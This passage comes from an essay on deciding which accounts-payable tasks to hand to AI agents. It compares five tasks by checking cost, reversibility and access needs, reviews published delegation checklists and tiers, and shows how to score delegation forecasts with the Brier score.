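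Some failures recur. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of its analytical tasks. Some tasks required agents to depart from the usual route, and 11 of the 13 agents did not get all three attempts right on any of these. A short trial will reveal a failure that happens every time.

### The five tasks assessed

The table applies six tests to the payments office, followed by a recommendation. It assumes the invented volumes and losses from earlier.

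| | Invoice matching | Bank details | Foreign tax | Supplier dispute | Merged approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of work | Routine | Routine | Engineering | Craft | Non-routine |
| Cost of checking | Often more than the £1.80 it saves | £5 for a phone call | A specialist's time | Months to judge the result | Partly automatic, partly months |
| Reversibility | Usually good | Often none | Fair, perhaps with a penalty | Poor once the offer is sent | Good for rules, poor for payments made under them |
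| Dependence on others | Needs a shared payment record | Supplier must confirm | Supplier may hold key facts | Supplier reacts to each offer | Managers at both firms must agree |
| Access needed | Read records, release capped payments | Change supplier records | Read invoices and tax rules | Read delivery records | Read both sets of rules |
| Trials required | A few months' work | Many years' work | At least a year's work | Too few similar cases | No repeats exist |
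| Recommendation | Delegate | Delegate with approval | Delegate with approval | Keep | Keep |

The office can tolerate some errors in invoice matching as long as it knows roughly how many to expect. It could test the agent on 3,000 invoices in under four months without letting the agent pay any. At an error rate of 0.5%, the agent would make about 15 harmful errors, and the office could estimate the true rate at between 0.3% and 0.8%. Even at 0.8%, the expected loss would be £32,000 a year, which the office should compare with the losses from its clerks' errors. It would still need to check one match in ten to catch repeated mistakes, block second payments for the same delivery and prevent the agent from changing bank details.

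Changes to suppliers' bank details are the clearest example of routine work that is not necessarily safe to delegate. With 200 changes a year, the office would need 15 years without a mistake to rule out an error rate of 0.1%. Even that would prove little if most of the requests were genuine, since an agent that approved everything would have a perfect record until the first fraud. The agent can find the supplier's file and prepare the change, but whatever its record, a clerk should ring the number on file before approving it.

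The recommendation for foreign tax is the most likely to change. The office handles 300 cases a year, so a year without errors would rule out an error rate above 1%, provided the next year's cases were similar. They may not be, because a new supplier could bring in a new country's rules. A specialist should approve every case at first, which will probably be quicker than working out the tax from scratch if the agent cites the rule it used. The office could then drop the approval for one recurring type of invoice at a time.

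In the supplier dispute and the merger, people should make the decisions, but an agent can do much of the preparation. It can draft an offer without permission to send it. For the merger, it can check last year's payments from both companies against the draft rules and list any that would have had no approver. That tests the rules, so it is useful even though nobody can test the agent on a second merger.

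An organisation using Perrow's grid alone would have delegated the bank details task in full and kept the whole merger task with people. For the other tasks, the recommendations are close to the grid's forecast. The extra tests matter most where an error is expensive or where a program can check parts of the task.

### Published checklists

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics to consider before delegating a task: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resources, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, subjectivity, and how much sensitive background information the task needs. They would give agents standing permissions for low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse. For high-stakes tasks, they would grant access only for the duration of the task and, where appropriate, require a person's approval. These proposals agree with the recommendations for invoices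 and bank details.

They also propose dividing a task until someone can verify each part, a method they call contract-first decomposition. It works for much of the merger. For example, a program can check that every payment has an approver. But further division won't produce a test of whether managers will accept the rules, so the method shows that people should keep that part.

Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, an article published by City University of Hong Kong Press, proposes that firms write a "delegation contract" for each workflow. This is an internal record of what an agent may do, not a legal agreement. It assigns the agent to one of three tiers:

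- Advisory. The agent drafts or recommends, and a person acts.
- Conditional automation. The agent acts only when specified evidence is present and no exception applies.
- Delegated execution. The agent completes a defined class of routine actions without prior approval, within limits and with monitoring.

In Holmström's example, a billing agent in the second tier is allowed to tell a customer the status of an invoice if the ledger entry matches, but not to waive a fee. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the other, even if the two actions are next to each other on the screen.

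The contract template has separate boxes for making financial commitments and for modifying master data, the permanent records that other work relies on. Changing a supplier's bank details modifies master data, so the form would distinguish it from invoice matching even though both are routine. The agent could work on these changes in the second tier if the required evidence included a clerk's record of the phone call. Invoice matching could eventually move to the third tier, while foreign tax would start in the first.

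The contracts fit the merger less well. Holmström designed them for recurrent workflows and exempts one-off drafting that a person substantially reviews. Redesigning payment approvals is a one-off task, but a mistake could affect thousands of payments, so it deserves more scrutiny than the exemption suggests.

Both checklists are proposals, and neither paper tests whether firms that use them have fewer losses. They also leave the hardest numbers to the user. The contract template has a space for performance thresholds but gives no values, so two offices could set different thresholds for the same agent. An office that can tolerate a 1% error rate could use the rule of three and require 300 varied cases without an error before moving an agent up a tier. Holmström would review the contract after any change of model, prompt, data source or policy, and the count should restart then too.

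### Writing forecasts down and scoring them

An organisation can find out how good its forecasts are only if it records them before the agent starts work. Each record should name the task, the version of the agent, its permissions and the checks people will carry out, and give the probability of a specific event by a specific date, such as "a 10% chance that uncaught invoice errors cost more than £40,000 by next December". A delegation contract already contains most of the other details, so adding a probability would be little extra work.

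The Brier score, which Rabanser and colleagues use to judge agents' confidence in their own work, can also judge these forecasts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Here *c*<sub>i</sub> is the forecast probability, *y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and *T* is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better in this form. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters get the best score on average by giving the probability they believe, so they have no reason to exaggerate.

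An office could test whether routineness is a useful guide by having two managers forecast error rates for the same 40 tasks. One would use routineness alone, and the other would consider how much effort checking takes, whether mistakes can be undone and what the agent can access. After a year, the office could score both sets of forecasts against the actual error rates. The scoring should include tasks that went well, because public incident records mostly leave them out.

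Forecasts of rare losses are much harder to score. On the earlier figures, the office has an 18% chance of losing £100,000 in a year to an uncaught error with bank details. Suppose one manager forecasts 18% and another 5%. In the 82% of years without a loss, the second manager gets the better score despite being wrong. If 100 similar offices pooled their results, about 18 would have a loss in the first year, and the 5% forecast would look clearly too low. A single office can instead score forecasts of more frequent events, such as how many planted false requests the agent flags. The estimate of a 60% chance that the first serious accident will start in software is even harder to score, because there will be only one first accident.

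Agents can make forecasts too. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents after each task how confident they were, and found that recent models' confidence matched their average success rate better than older models' did. But on general assistant tasks, recent models were no better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures. For example, an agent might say it was 90% confident about each of ten invoices and get nine right, but the office would still not know which one was wrong.

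A good forecast can also lead people to prevent the event it predicts. If the office responds to the 18% figure by phoning every supplier, and the calls catch nine in ten of the errors, the chance of a loss falls to about 2%. A year without a loss would then not show whether 18% was right. The office should record both figures, 18% without the calls and 2% with them, and score only the one that matches what its clerks did.
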